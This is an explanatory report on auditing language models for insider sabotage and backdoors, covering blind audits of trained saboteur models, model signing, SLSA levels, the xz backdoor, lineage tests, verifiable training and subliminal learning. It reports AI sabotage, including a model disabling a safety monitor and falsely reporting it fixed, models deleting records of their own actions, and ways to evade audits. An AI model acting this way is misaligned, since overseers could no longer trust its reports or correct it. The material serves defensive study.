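Developers also use blind audits to test whether their pre-release checks would catch a model that is itself a saboteur. METR had judged that Anthropic's earlier tests were not sensitive enough to rule out such a model.

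In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic. They started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of the company's code, and trained it on real internal tasks with answers from a model instructed to do damage. That model was told to introduce subtle flaws for two of the saboteurs and to do as much damage as possible for the third. All three sometimes sabotaged tasks openly. For example, when asked in a Petri test to repair a crashing safety monitor, the most destructive one disabled the monitor's checks and reported that the problem was fixed.

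The audit covered these three models and two benign ones. Petri generated about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge which models were saboteurs. He put the probability above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

Petri's own reports and average scores exposed only the most destructive saboteur. Its notes on individual conversations almost always identified the sabotage by the other two, but Petri's summaries of thousands of conversations omitted this evidence. The benign models also sometimes behaved badly, which hid the difference in the averages. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including those that scored highest for bizarre behavior.

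Those benign models were less well behaved than Anthropic's released models, which made the audit harder. Petri's scores alone would have separated all three saboteurs from the ordinary Sonnet 4.5.

The audit was easy in other ways. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide from auditors. They sometimes stated their goal in their written reasoning, and they sabotaged some coding tasks unrelated to Anthropic. Open sabotage is also easier to prove. If a model deletes test files while claiming to fix them, one conversation can be enough to prove it. A subtle saboteur makes mistakes that an honest model might also make, so the auditor faces the same statistical problem as with a weakened model. The researchers say their automated auditors have not done this kind of investigation effectively. A saboteur might also recognize tests and behave well until it is sure the work is real.

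The result therefore supports only the claim that Anthropic's audit would probably detect a model that sabotaged its work without trying to hide it. It doesn't address METR's concern about a model that did try to hide it. The result also concerns how a model behaves as an agent, so it doesn't show that the audit would find a backdoor planted by a human insider.

### Few independent trials

The number of audits in these experiments can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because repeating an audit of one model improves the estimate for that model but provides little evidence about models with different secrets.

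| Experiment | Audits | Different secrets | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-objectives game | 4 teams | 1 | 0 |
| AuditBench | 11,648 agent runs | 14 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning auditor, all tools | 260 agent runs | 8 | 5 |
| Narrow secret loyalties | 1,800 responses at levels 1 to 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Overt saboteurs | 1 human auditor | 3 | 2 |

Three different teams succeeded in the hidden-objectives game, but even if their results were independent, a true success rate as low as 37% would be consistent with three successes at 95% confidence. Follow-up tests can't fully make up for the small number of teams. Taylor and colleagues warn that a method that works after the answers are known might not have helped during the game.

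AI agents can repeat an audit thousands of times, but Anthropic found that its agents sometimes failed in ways a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation. So a tool that doesn't help an agent might still help an experienced researcher.

Blind audits have covered too few different hidden behaviors, and repeating them on the same models would not fix this. Developers would need many more teams to create models independently, including unsabotaged models with unusual but harmless habits. Some of those teams would need to know the audit methods and train their models to evade them.

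## Signatures, provenance records and lineage tests

Many of the methods described so far rely on something the saboteur may have supplied, such as the training data or the parent model. An auditor has more reason to trust these if the developer recorded which files went into training and which came out, and if nobody could alter the record afterward. Software companies keep such records for ordinary programs, and some have begun to adapt them to AI models.

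### Hashes, signatures and transparency logs

A cryptographic hash turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. With SHA-256, a common hash, the digest is 64 characters long. Changing one weight in a checkpoint produces a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to create two different files with the same digest. Two people can therefore check that they have the same 26-gigabyte model by comparing digests.

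Signing the digest with a private key ties the file to the key's owner. A certificate authority identifies that owner by issuing a certificate, a signed statement that links the key to a person, a company or an automated job.

A transparency log is a list of signing events that can grow but nobody can secretly edit. The log's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one digest, the root, covers the whole list. If the log's operator changed or deleted an old entry, the log would no longer match earlier roots, and anyone who had saved one could notice. Proving that an entry is in a log of a million entries takes only about 20 digests.

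### Signing a checkpoint

In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a tool called model-signing. It normally uses Sigstore, an open-source project that issues certificates and runs a transparency log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, describe how it works. Suppose an engineer has just finished fine-tuning a model:

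1. The tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer.
2. It lists the files and their digests in a manifest, so that one signature can cover them all.
3. The engineer, or the training job itself, logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a new key and soon expires.
4. The tool signs the manifest and records the signature and certificate in the log.
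5. It saves the signature, the certificate and the proof of the log entry in a separate file that travels with the model.

A customer who receives the model has to tell the tool which signer and identity provider to expect, because otherwise a valid signature from a stranger would pass. The tool checks the certificate, the log entry and the signature, then hashes the files again and compares the digests with the manifest. If one weight has changed, verification fails.

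A valid signature proves that the files are exactly the ones the named identity signed, but not that the training was honest, because the tool doesn't check what the weights do. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend checking the signature every time someone uses the model, including when it becomes the starting point for another model. This would stop someone from swapping in a different parent model, but a parent sabotaged by its own trainer would still pass the check.

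Signing can still catch some insiders, depending on when the model is signed. CoSAI points out that an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication, and recommends signing at both points. If the digests match, nobody changed the files in between. This protects against an employee who can reach the storage system but not against one who runs the training job.

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that Sigstore records signing events in a log called Rekor, which anyone can use to check a model's signature. The log makes it visible when a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, but it can't prevent the release, although Sigstore presents it as a way to do so. Someone at the company therefore has to watch for entries that nobody can account for, and an entry will look routine if the saboteur's job includes signing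 models.

### SLSA's levels

A signature on the finished files doesn't record how they were made. The best-known guidelines for recording this are SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which cover the build, the process that turns source code into a finished program. For a model, the closest equivalent to the build is the training run, and the closest to the source code is the combination of training code, settings and data.

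| Level | Requirement | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of how the build was made | Catch mistakes |
| Build L2 | A hosted platform produces and signs the record | Detect tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | Builds can't affect one another or reach the signing key | Prevent tampering during the build |
| Source L1 | Version control | Identify each version |
| Source L2 | A permanent history of who changed what | Trace changes to people |
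| Source L3 | The system enforces the organization's rules | Show that nobody skipped them |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people agree to each change | Resist insiders |

An attack in May 2026 showed why the difference between Build L2 and L3 matters. Attackers ran their own code inside the release process of TanStack, a collection of web-development tools, and stole a signing credential from the memory of the computer running it. They published 84 malicious package files, and the attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The packages carried valid attestations (signed statements about how the files were produced) that named the correct repository and release process.

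SLSA (2026) explained afterward that the platform met only Build L2 and the isolation required at L3 would have blocked this attack. Checking for the expected builder would not have helped, because the attackers used the real one. But both release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure, so an alert for packages published by failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes.

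Even Build L3 would not stop an engineer from training on poisoned data. It requires the platform to carry out the declared process faithfully, but the engineer could declare a process that includes that data. SLSA also does not guarantee that the record lists every input. A build may download files while it runs, and the platform records these only on a best-effort basis, so the record might omit a poisoned dataset that a training script fetched partway through.

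The levels also apply to one build at a time. A fine-tune could reach Build L3 even if its parent model came with no records, so an auditor has to check each ancestor separately.

### What a record of a training run would need

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a more specific record for language models. The record would cover the datasets and how the developer sampled them, the training code, the software environment, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), the hardware, and run details such as start and end times and a digest of the logs. The developer would sign these claims and tie them to the finished model's digest.

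For insider sabotage, the record should also identify the parent model and the people who approved each change. That list has no separate entry for either. The table compares what an auditor would need with what two current formats can record. OMS (OpenSSF Model Signing) is the format the model-signing tool produces.

| What to record | What it lets an auditor check | Current formats |
|---|---|---|
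| Dataset digests | Whether the data handed over are the data used | OMS can cover dataset files; SLSA can list them as inputs |
| Code version | Which code ran | SLSA build record |
| Parent's digest | Whether a comparison uses the true parent | SLSA can list it as an input |
| Hyperparameters and random seeds | Whether the settings were unusual | SLSA, if someone passes them to the platform as build parameters |
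| Hardware | Whether a rerun uses similar machines | Planned for OMS |
| Approvals | Whether a second person agreed | SLSA source track, with no standard format |

Dataset digests would expose a saboteur who handed over a cleaned copy of the training data, because the copy's digest would not match the recorded one. This works only if the training platform computes the digest from the data it feeds to the model. If the saboteur's script reports the digest, it can hash a clean file and train on a poisoned one.

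*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes storing only hashes of some details, including the random seeds. This keeps the details confidential while still letting an auditor confirm a value that the developer later discloses. But no one can examine the settings or repeat the training from the hashes alone.

Special hardware could make the platform's statements harder to fake. *Atlas* (2025) describes a system that uses trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that can sign statements about what they ran. Large models train on thousands of processors at once, but the paper lists coordination between many such environments as future work.

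So far, adopters have mostly signed finished files. CoSAI reports that every model NVIDIA has published in its NGC Catalog since March 2025 has an OMS signature, and NVIDIA says it signs each version of a model separately. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, that signs models automatically when their creators upload them. Automatic signing puts a valid signature even on a model that someone tampered with before the upload.

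CoSAI describes three levels of signing adoption: signing a model's files, linking each model's signature to those of its ancestors, and attaching structured records of its training. The OMS format mostly supports the first level. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (June 2025), Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues still listed training data sources and hardware as information they hoped to add. CoSAI's September 2025 paper also described signed provenance as a goal for future releases.

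### The xz Utils backdoor

The best-documented attack by a trusted software maintainer is the 2024 backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools used across Linux systems. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces it to October 2021, when someone using the name Jia Tan began sending harmless improvements to the project. In 2022, accounts that were probably fake pressed its volunteer maintainer, Lasse Collin, to share control. By the end of that year, Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 published their first official release.

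In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a malicious program in the project's files, disguised as test data, and released version 5.6.0 the next day. The downloadable archive contained a modified build script that was absent from the public repository. When someone built certain Linux packages from the archive, the script extracted the malicious program and inserted it into the compression library. On several versions of Linux, the standard remote login program loads this library, so the attacker could have run commands on those machines without logging in.

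Signature checks on the backdoored xz archives would have passed. Collin, writing as Larhzu in *xz backdoor*, says that Jia Tan created and signed them. A transparency log would have shown a maintainer signing a release, which was part of Jia Tan's job. Access controls would not have helped either, because Jia Tan had permission to make releases.

Comparing the archive with the repository might have exposed the script. Adams (2024) suggested this check on a Fedora Linux mailing list and pointed out that signatures don't help when the signer can't be trusted. But archives often include generated build files that the repository lacks, so an extra file would not have looked suspicious by itself, and someone would have had to read it to notice anything wrong.

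A stronger rule would have required a hosted platform to build releases directly from the repository. Jia Tan would then have had to put the script in the repository, where other people could see it. Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository on the day the attack became public.

A second reviewer might also have stopped the attack, although the malicious program was in compressed files that nobody could read. According to the project's existing notes, many of its test files had no source code because people had made them by hand. A careful reviewer could have asked how to reproduce the new ones. However, a few days after the release, Jia Tan added a subtle typo that turned off a security feature, and the project's history lists Collin as the committer. If that entry is genuine, a second person handled a malicious change and missed it.

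The backdoor's effect on performance exposed it. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) reports that logins used too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was producing errors. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.3 without it. Others had seen the memory errors weeks earlier, but Jia Tan had published a misleading fix and then a new version of the backdoor. Freund, who was not a security researcher, traced the problem about five weeks after the first backdoored release, before most Linux distributions had adopted it.

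A sabotaged checkpoint would probably offer fewer accidental clues than the xz backdoor, which slowed logins. Models of the same size and design do the same calculations for each token whether or not they have a backdoor, so replies would not slow down. The weights are also as unreadable as the xz test files, so a reviewer can verify almost nothing by looking at a finished checkpoint's files and would do better to review the code, settings and data before training starts.

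### Two-person approval and tamper-evident logs

SLSA's highest source level requires two trusted people to agree to every change on a protected branch, the version of the code from which the organization makes releases. The approval applies to the final version, so nobody can add anything after the review. A lone saboteur then has to deceive a colleague or recruit one. If 1 employee in 1,000 were willing to sabotage a model, a randomly assigned reviewer would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being willing too. But a saboteur who chooses the reviewer can pick a friend or someone careless.

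A rule that two people must approve each change fails if one person controls both accounts. The attacker behind Jia Tan, the account used to plant the xz Utils backdoor, apparently used several invented identities to gain the trust of the project's maintainer, Lasse Collin, and could have used a second trusted account to approve the malicious files. A company that knows its employees is harder to deceive this way than an online project run by volunteers, but an attacker could achieve the same effect with stolen credentials.

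SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so two people would normally have to review a change made by an AI agent. But an organization may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from this review, such as a program that updates software dependencies. SLSA requires that no single person be able to influence the robot's identity or code. An AI agent that edits training data would be a poor candidate for this exemption, because text it reads while working could influence what it does.

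The organization's systems also have to enforce the approval, or an employee can get around it, as happened at xAI. Under SLSA's third source level, the system itself applies the rules and records that it did so. Administrators of that system can still bypass the rules, and SLSA lists these administrators among the adversaries a company should consider.

A tamper-evident log helps against administrators, and against saboteurs who try to delete evidence of what they did. Some of OpenAI's models deleted records of their own actions. A log built like Rekor would have revealed the deletion if someone had saved an earlier root where the models couldn't reach it. If a company stores the log and its only saved roots on the same system, an intruder could rewrite both so that they still match.

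Such a log doesn't guarantee that its entries are true, since a saboteur can enter a false description of a training job. The false entry may still help investigators, because the saboteur can't later replace it with a more convenient one. Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining this kind of logging with access controls and insider-threat programs. They consider all of these defenses underdeveloped for AI and doubt that market incentives alone will be enough to get them funded.

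### Testing whether two models are related

When records are missing or the saboteur may have falsified them, an auditor can test a model's ancestry statistically. This is often necessary for public models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no documented parent, and that nobody verifies the parents that uploaders do list.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test, with a known false positive rate, for whether two models started from separate random weights. The test relies on the order of the hidden units in each layer, which is arbitrary in a new model and normally stays the same during fine-tuning.

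For each layer, the test pairs every hidden unit in one model with a different unit in the other so that the total similarity of their weights is as high as possible. If unit i in the first model pairs with unit π(i) in the second, and the layer has h units, the test computes the Spearman correlation

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1)).

If units 1 to 5 in one model pair with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 in the other, the squared differences sum to 2 and the Spearman correlation, r, is 0.9. When one model is a fine-tune of the other, most units pair with their counterparts and r is close to 1. When the models are unrelated, the pairing is effectively random and r is close to 0. A layer in Llama 2 7B has 11,008 of these units, so even a correlation as high as 0.05 would occur by chance less than once in a million comparisons.

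The test converts r to a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least that high if the models were unrelated. It then combines the p-values from all L layers with Fisher's method, which compares

X = −2 Σ ln p_l

with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom. If the auditor treats a combined p-value below 0.001 as evidence of a relationship, the test will wrongly link 0.1% of unrelated pairs. This holds whatever data the models learned from, provided that the training of at least one model treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do.

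Zhu and colleagues tried the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values of practically zero. One of the fine-tunes had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on. Two other models that the team trained on the same data, starting from different random weights, did not appear related, so the test was not just detecting similar training data.

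A saboteur can defeat this version by reordering the hidden units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues therefore created a second version for a common type of layer where two matrices feed the same hidden units. It pairs the two models' units twice, once using each matrix's activations, and checks whether the pairings agree. Any reordering has to change both matrices in the same way, so the pairings still agree afterward. The second version separated all the related pairs of models from the 141 unrelated pairs, and it still worked when the team retrained single layers from scratch. Its p-values were accurate in the experiments, but the first version's mathematical guarantee doesn't apply to it.

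Tests based on weights can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. The two models may share no weights, but the new one could still have learned hidden behaviors from the other.

### Finding the exact parent

Two models can be related without one being the other's parent. Two fine-tunes of the same model are related, for example, and Zhu and colleagues' test is designed to link them. An auditor who wants to subtract the parent's weights also needs to know which of the related models is the parent.

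Suppose the true parent has weights P, and the checkpoint has weights P + T + S, where T is the change from honest training and S is the sabotage. Subtracting P leaves T + S. If the auditor instead subtracts a sibling with weights P + R, where R is the change from the sibling's own training, the result is T + S − R, and R may be much larger than S. Comparing activations has the same problem, because the differences also reflect the sibling's separate training.

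Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, tries to identify a model's parent from a sample of its weights. For a 7-billion-weight model, it reads 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes, and compares four kinds of statistics with those of known models. In a test with eight candidate parents, it chose the right one for all 13 models and raised no false alarms on 107 unrelated pairs. With so few test cases, the true success rate could be as low as 79% and the false alarm rate as high as 2.8%, each at 95% confidence.

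Those 107 pairs also left out the hardest comparisons for an auditor, which involve wrong parents from the same family, such as a different version of Mistral-7B. The researchers excluded these because they are also related to the suspect. When two candidates from one family score almost equally, the tool reports a tie. This is a sensible precaution in a public tool that could damage someone's reputation, but it doesn't tell the auditor which parent to subtract.

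The task is harder with queries alone. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, give two models the same T random prompts and measure how often they choose the same next token:

μ = (number of prompts with the same next token) / T.

One lineage test classifies a suspect model as derived from another only if their outputs agree significantly more often than the suspect's outputs agree with those of any of several unrelated control models. In trials on more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of those that existed. The trials did not cover developers who deliberately alter a model's outputs to hide its origin, as a saboteur might.

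*TokenPrint* (2026) reports a test in which only the exact parent counted as a correct match. The test used five models that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning other companies' models on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. For each model, it ranked 33 candidate parents by how similar their outputs were to the model's. The true parent ranked first for one model and second for the other four. In two of those four cases, the top candidate was the instruction-tuned version of the true parent, which an auditor could easily mistake for it.

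A digest of the parent model, recorded by the training platform, would identify it exactly and make lineage estimates unnecessary. If the only record comes from the suspect, a lineage test can show that the named parent is unrelated to the checkpoint. The test is less likely to catch a contractor who claims to have fine-tuned a public model but really started from a backdoored version of it, because the checkpoint does descend from the public model. Comparing the checkpoint's weights with the public original's could still reveal the backdoor.

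## Checking a checkpoint by rerunning its training

An auditor who has the recorded data, code and settings can repeat the training and see whether it produces the same weights. Software engineers check finished programs in a similar way, and an old attack on compilers shows how the check can fail.

### The compiler backdoor

A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into machine code, which computers run. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler backdoor that leaves no trace in source code. Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, made two changes to a compiler:

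1. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that worked for any account.
2. When it compiled its own source code, it added both changes to the new compiler.

After compiling the altered source once, Thompson could delete the changes from it. The clean source would still produce a backdoored compiler, which would produce a backdoored login program. Thompson concluded that no amount of reading source code protects people from code they can't trust.

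Many software projects now use reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical file. An independent rebuild exposes a release that doesn't match its source. For example, a copy of xz Utils built from the public repository would not have contained the backdoor. But rebuilding doesn't expose Thompson's attack, because everyone who uses the same compiler gets the same backdoor.

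*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) describes a test that can detect Thompson's backdoor in a compiler. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source with a second, trusted compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. The first result may contain different machine code from the suspect, because a different compiler produced it. But if the suspect has not been tampered with, both programs do what the source specifies, so they should translate that source into identical files. The second result should therefore match the suspect bit for bit. If the suspect contains the backdoor, it won't match. The test works only if compilation is repeatable and the trusted compiler doesn't contain the same backdoor.

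A model's source is its training data, code, settings and random seeds, and its machine code is the weights. Rerunning the training can expose weights that someone edited afterward, or poisoned data that the saboteur left out of the records. But training a large model can take months, and honest reruns rarely produce identical weights. A reviewer also can't work out what a model will do by reading its dataset, the way a programmer can work out what a program will do by reading its source code.

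### Proof-of-learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed checking a training run in segments. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model and to check work done by outside computers. Their method works as follows:

1. The trainer saves the weights every k steps and records the settings, the examples in each batch and digests of those examples.
2. The trainer signs the log and gives it a timestamp.
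3. The auditor checks the starting weights. If the trainer claims they were random, a statistical test checks their distribution. If they came from a parent model, the parent needs its own log.
4. The auditor loads a saved checkpoint W_t, repeats the next k steps, and obtains W′_{t+k}.
5. The segment passes if the distance between W′_{t+k} and the recorded W_{t+k} is at most δ.

The tolerance δ must be larger than the normal difference between honest reruns but much smaller than the distance between two independently trained models. For a small image classifier, repeating one step gave an error of about 0.1% of that distance. Repeating the whole run gave about 96%, even with the same starting weights and batches, so an auditor who compared only the final weights could hardly have told an honest rerun from an unrelated model.

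To save computing time, Jia and colleagues rerun only the segments with the largest weight changes, where they expect a forger's errors to be easiest to detect. A saboteur who knows this rule has a reason to keep the weight changes small.

### Forged training logs

Many checkpoints can fall within the tolerance, so a passing segment shows only that the recorded step is plausible, as *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. Researchers later forged logs that passed the check, for instance by choosing convenient starting weights or constructing training examples that moved the weights where they wanted. Several of the method's inventors helped write *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), which describes a trade-off between saving computation and verifying accurately. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for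 LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024), these inventors also acknowledged that nobody could yet formally prove such a method secure.

Proof-of-learning was also designed for a different opponent, someone who claims a model without having trained it. An insider did train the model but wants to hide something that went into the training, and may be willing to spend extra computing power on a convincing log.

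### Proof-of-training-data

Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud set a stricter goal in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, which is to catch a trainer who reports a false dataset, even one who spends more computing power than the original run needed. They compute the random seed from the dataset, which blocks some forgeries.

To catch invented checkpoints, they use the fact that models briefly memorize what they have just seen. For an example d and weights W, they compute

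m(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

When a model trains on a piece of data, its memorization of that data rises sharply and then slowly falls. Each checkpoint should therefore show unusually strong memorization of the data used in the training segment just before it. The auditor can test this on 1% of the data without retraining anything. In experiments with GPT-2, an early language model, the test detected a training log that joined two different runs and another that included checkpoints made by averaging.

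Rerunning the affected segment can detect undeclared data, which the memorization test can't do because the auditor doesn't have the extra examples to test. When the researchers secretly added 5% computer code to one segment of ordinary web text, the rerun produced clearly different weights. But they acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments and can't yet detect inserted backdoors. The protocol also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, an important part of how developers now train models, because its training data don't exist in advance.

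A client who hires a contractor to fine-tune a model can use a test that needs less compute than rerunning the training. Zhang and colleagues have the client add a few harmless backdoors to the dataset, each linking a trigger phrase to a signature phrase. If the finished model responds to the triggers with the signature phrases, the contractor almost certainly used the client's data. The test doesn't show whether the contractor also used other data.

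### Dealing with rounding errors

Even without sabotage, reruns of the same training differ, partly because computers round their results and different processors add numbers in different orders. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. These differences grow over the many additions in training.

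*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that made training give identical results on three types of graphics processor. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds after each layer, and records which way borderline values were rounded. When rerunning the training, the auditor copies those rounding choices where needed, which was at most about 25 times per training step in the paper's tests. The final weights then match exactly, so the auditor doesn't have to allow for small differences.

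If the weights don't match, the auditor can find the first difference by binary search, comparing digests at the midpoint and then halving the remaining range. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. An investigator can then look up who had access to the training job at that point. A dishonest trainer could falsify some of the rounding choices, but this only lets them choose among models trained on the declared data, not plant an arbitrary backdoor.

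*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a tolerance but applies it to the gradients instead of the weights. The tolerance is set by measuring how much honest reruns vary across ten processors. The check wrongly rejected honest training at most 1.1% of the time and required 14.3% more computing. An attack designed to stay within the tolerance never succeeded against it, but the same attack defeated both proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data in at least one test. The paper doesn't cover sabotage that leaves the gradients within the tolerance, or tampering with the optimizer's saved state.

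### How many segments to rerun

Suppose a run has N segments, the saboteur altered a of them, and the auditor reruns q at random. If a rerun always exposes an altered segment, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − C(N − a, q) / C(N, q),

where C(n, q) is the number of ways to choose q items from n. With 1,000 segments, 5 of them altered, and 100 reruns, this is

1 − (900 × 899 × 898 × 897 × 896) / (1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997 × 996) ≈ 41%.

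| Altered segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 100 reruns catch one | Reruns needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 50 | more than 99% | 57 |

Rerunning random segments works well against widespread tampering but poorly when only a few segments were altered. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, which could fit into a single segment of a large run. The auditor should also rerun segments with unusually large weight changes, and always the last one, because that rerun would not reproduce the finished weights if someone had edited them. The trainer also has to hand over the complete log before learning which segments the auditor will choose.

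If a tolerance wrongly rejects 0.5% of honest segments and the errors are independent, an audit of 450 segments has about a 90% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor should rerun a failed segment on the original type of hardware before accusing anyone.

Storing the checkpoints is another cost, and rerunning a segment usually also requires the optimizer's state, which can be larger than the weights.

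### Checking while the model trains

An auditor can avoid storing all those checkpoints by checking some steps during training. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) keep a signed log with a digest of every batch and a fingerprint of the weights before and after every step. Their system immediately reruns a random 1% of the steps. It makes each fingerprint by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix and hashing the result, so a small edit to the weights should change the fingerprint. In a test on a model with 100 million weights, they tried to alter the finished model while preserving its fingerprint, and the system detected every reported attempt.

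Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of data tampering at levels large enough for effective poisoning, but they spread the tampering evenly across the run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being rerun, a saboteur who alters only five steps has about a 5% chance of being caught by a rerun. The saboteur would have to alter about 299 steps for that chance to reach 95%.

The system also depends on a signing program that runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma scramble the program's code and assume that the trainer can't copy, alter or imitate it, though someone with full control of the machine would have a strong reason to try.

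Attested hardware, such as a trusted execution environment, moves this trust to the processor. This is much faster than rerunning the training, but Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from even one processor can defeat the guarantee. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another proposal, in which the trainer and the auditor agree on a neutral group of computers to run the checks. A company worried about its own staff could similarly reserve computers that nobody on the training team can administer.

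### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust the hardware or repeat the training. The trainer publishes commitments, short strings that fix the data and weights without revealing them. The trainer then proves that running the declared calculation on the committed data and starting weights produces the committed final weights.

The trainer's software rewrites each training step as equations in whole numbers, with remainders taken after division by a large prime. Much of the computation is adding up products. A method called sumcheck checks a claim about a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, each with a new random challenge. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a false claim has a negligible chance of passing them all.

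The auditor can check such a proof in seconds or less, but producing it is slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an image classifier. *zkDL* (2023) describes its method as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training.

Xia, Xu and Wang report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) that *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended such proofs to fine-tuning language models with 3 to 13 billion weights. Each step took 122 to 249 seconds to prove. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take about 29 days. The method covers only LoRA adapters, so it doesn't establish how the parent model was trained.

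| Method | Largest language model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization tests | 1 billion weights | 1.3% of the training computation, plus any reruns |
| Exact rerun with recorded rounding | 117 million weights | Training takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long |
| Signed log with 1% of steps rerun | 2 billion weights | Training takes up to 1.19 times as long |
| Zero-knowledge proof of adapter training | 13 billion weights | About 1,000 times as long as the training step |

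The largest current models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, so none of these tests shows that the methods work at that scale.

Liang and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving a finished model's test score instead of proving how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor picks the test questions. This stops a saboteur from submitting a different model for the test or tuning the model to the questions, but a good score doesn't rule out a backdoor.

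### When the declared data are poisoned

A successful rerun shows that the declared recipe produced the checkpoint, but not that the recipe was free of sabotage. If the saboteur put poisoned examples in the declared dataset, the rerun reproduces the backdoor and the weights match. Attested hardware and cryptographic proofs have the same limit. An engineer whose job is to assemble the training data may not need to falsify any records to add poisoned examples.

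Rerunning the training still helps, because it makes it harder for the saboteur to give the auditor a cleaned copy of the data. Egler and colleagues' auditing agent detected far more attacks when it had the dataset, and a rerun could confirm that the dataset was the one used in training. The auditor would then have to find the poison in it.

A zero-knowledge proof can make this task harder because it keeps the training data secret. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes zero-knowledge proofs that every training example came from an approved set and that the trainer respected limits on the data's use. A poisoned example from an approved source would still pass, so the auditor needs access to the data as well as the proof.

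### Subliminal learning

An auditor with access to the training data may still find nothing suspicious in it. In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They gave one model, the teacher, a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers, then fine-tuned another copy of the original model, the student, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

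Harmful traits spread in the same way. A teacher trained to misbehave produced students that sometimes gave harmful answers, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the training data. Language models that examined the data could not reliably detect the hidden traits.

The effect was strong when teacher and student started from the same model and usually disappeared when they started from different ones. A short calculation helps explain this. Let the shared starting weights be θ and the teacher's weights θ + εv, where v is the direction of the teacher's change and ε is small. On an input x, the two models' outputs differ by about εJ(x)v, where J(x) describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the student takes one small step toward imitating the teacher's outputs, its weights change by

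u = ηε × average of J(x)ᵀJ(x)v,

where η is the step size. The dot product of the two changes is then

u · v = ηε × average of ‖J(x)v‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore either moves toward the teacher along v or doesn't move along v at all, whatever the inputs are about. A student that started from different weights has a different J(x), so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The calculation covers only one small step, and the evidence for full training runs comes from the experiments.

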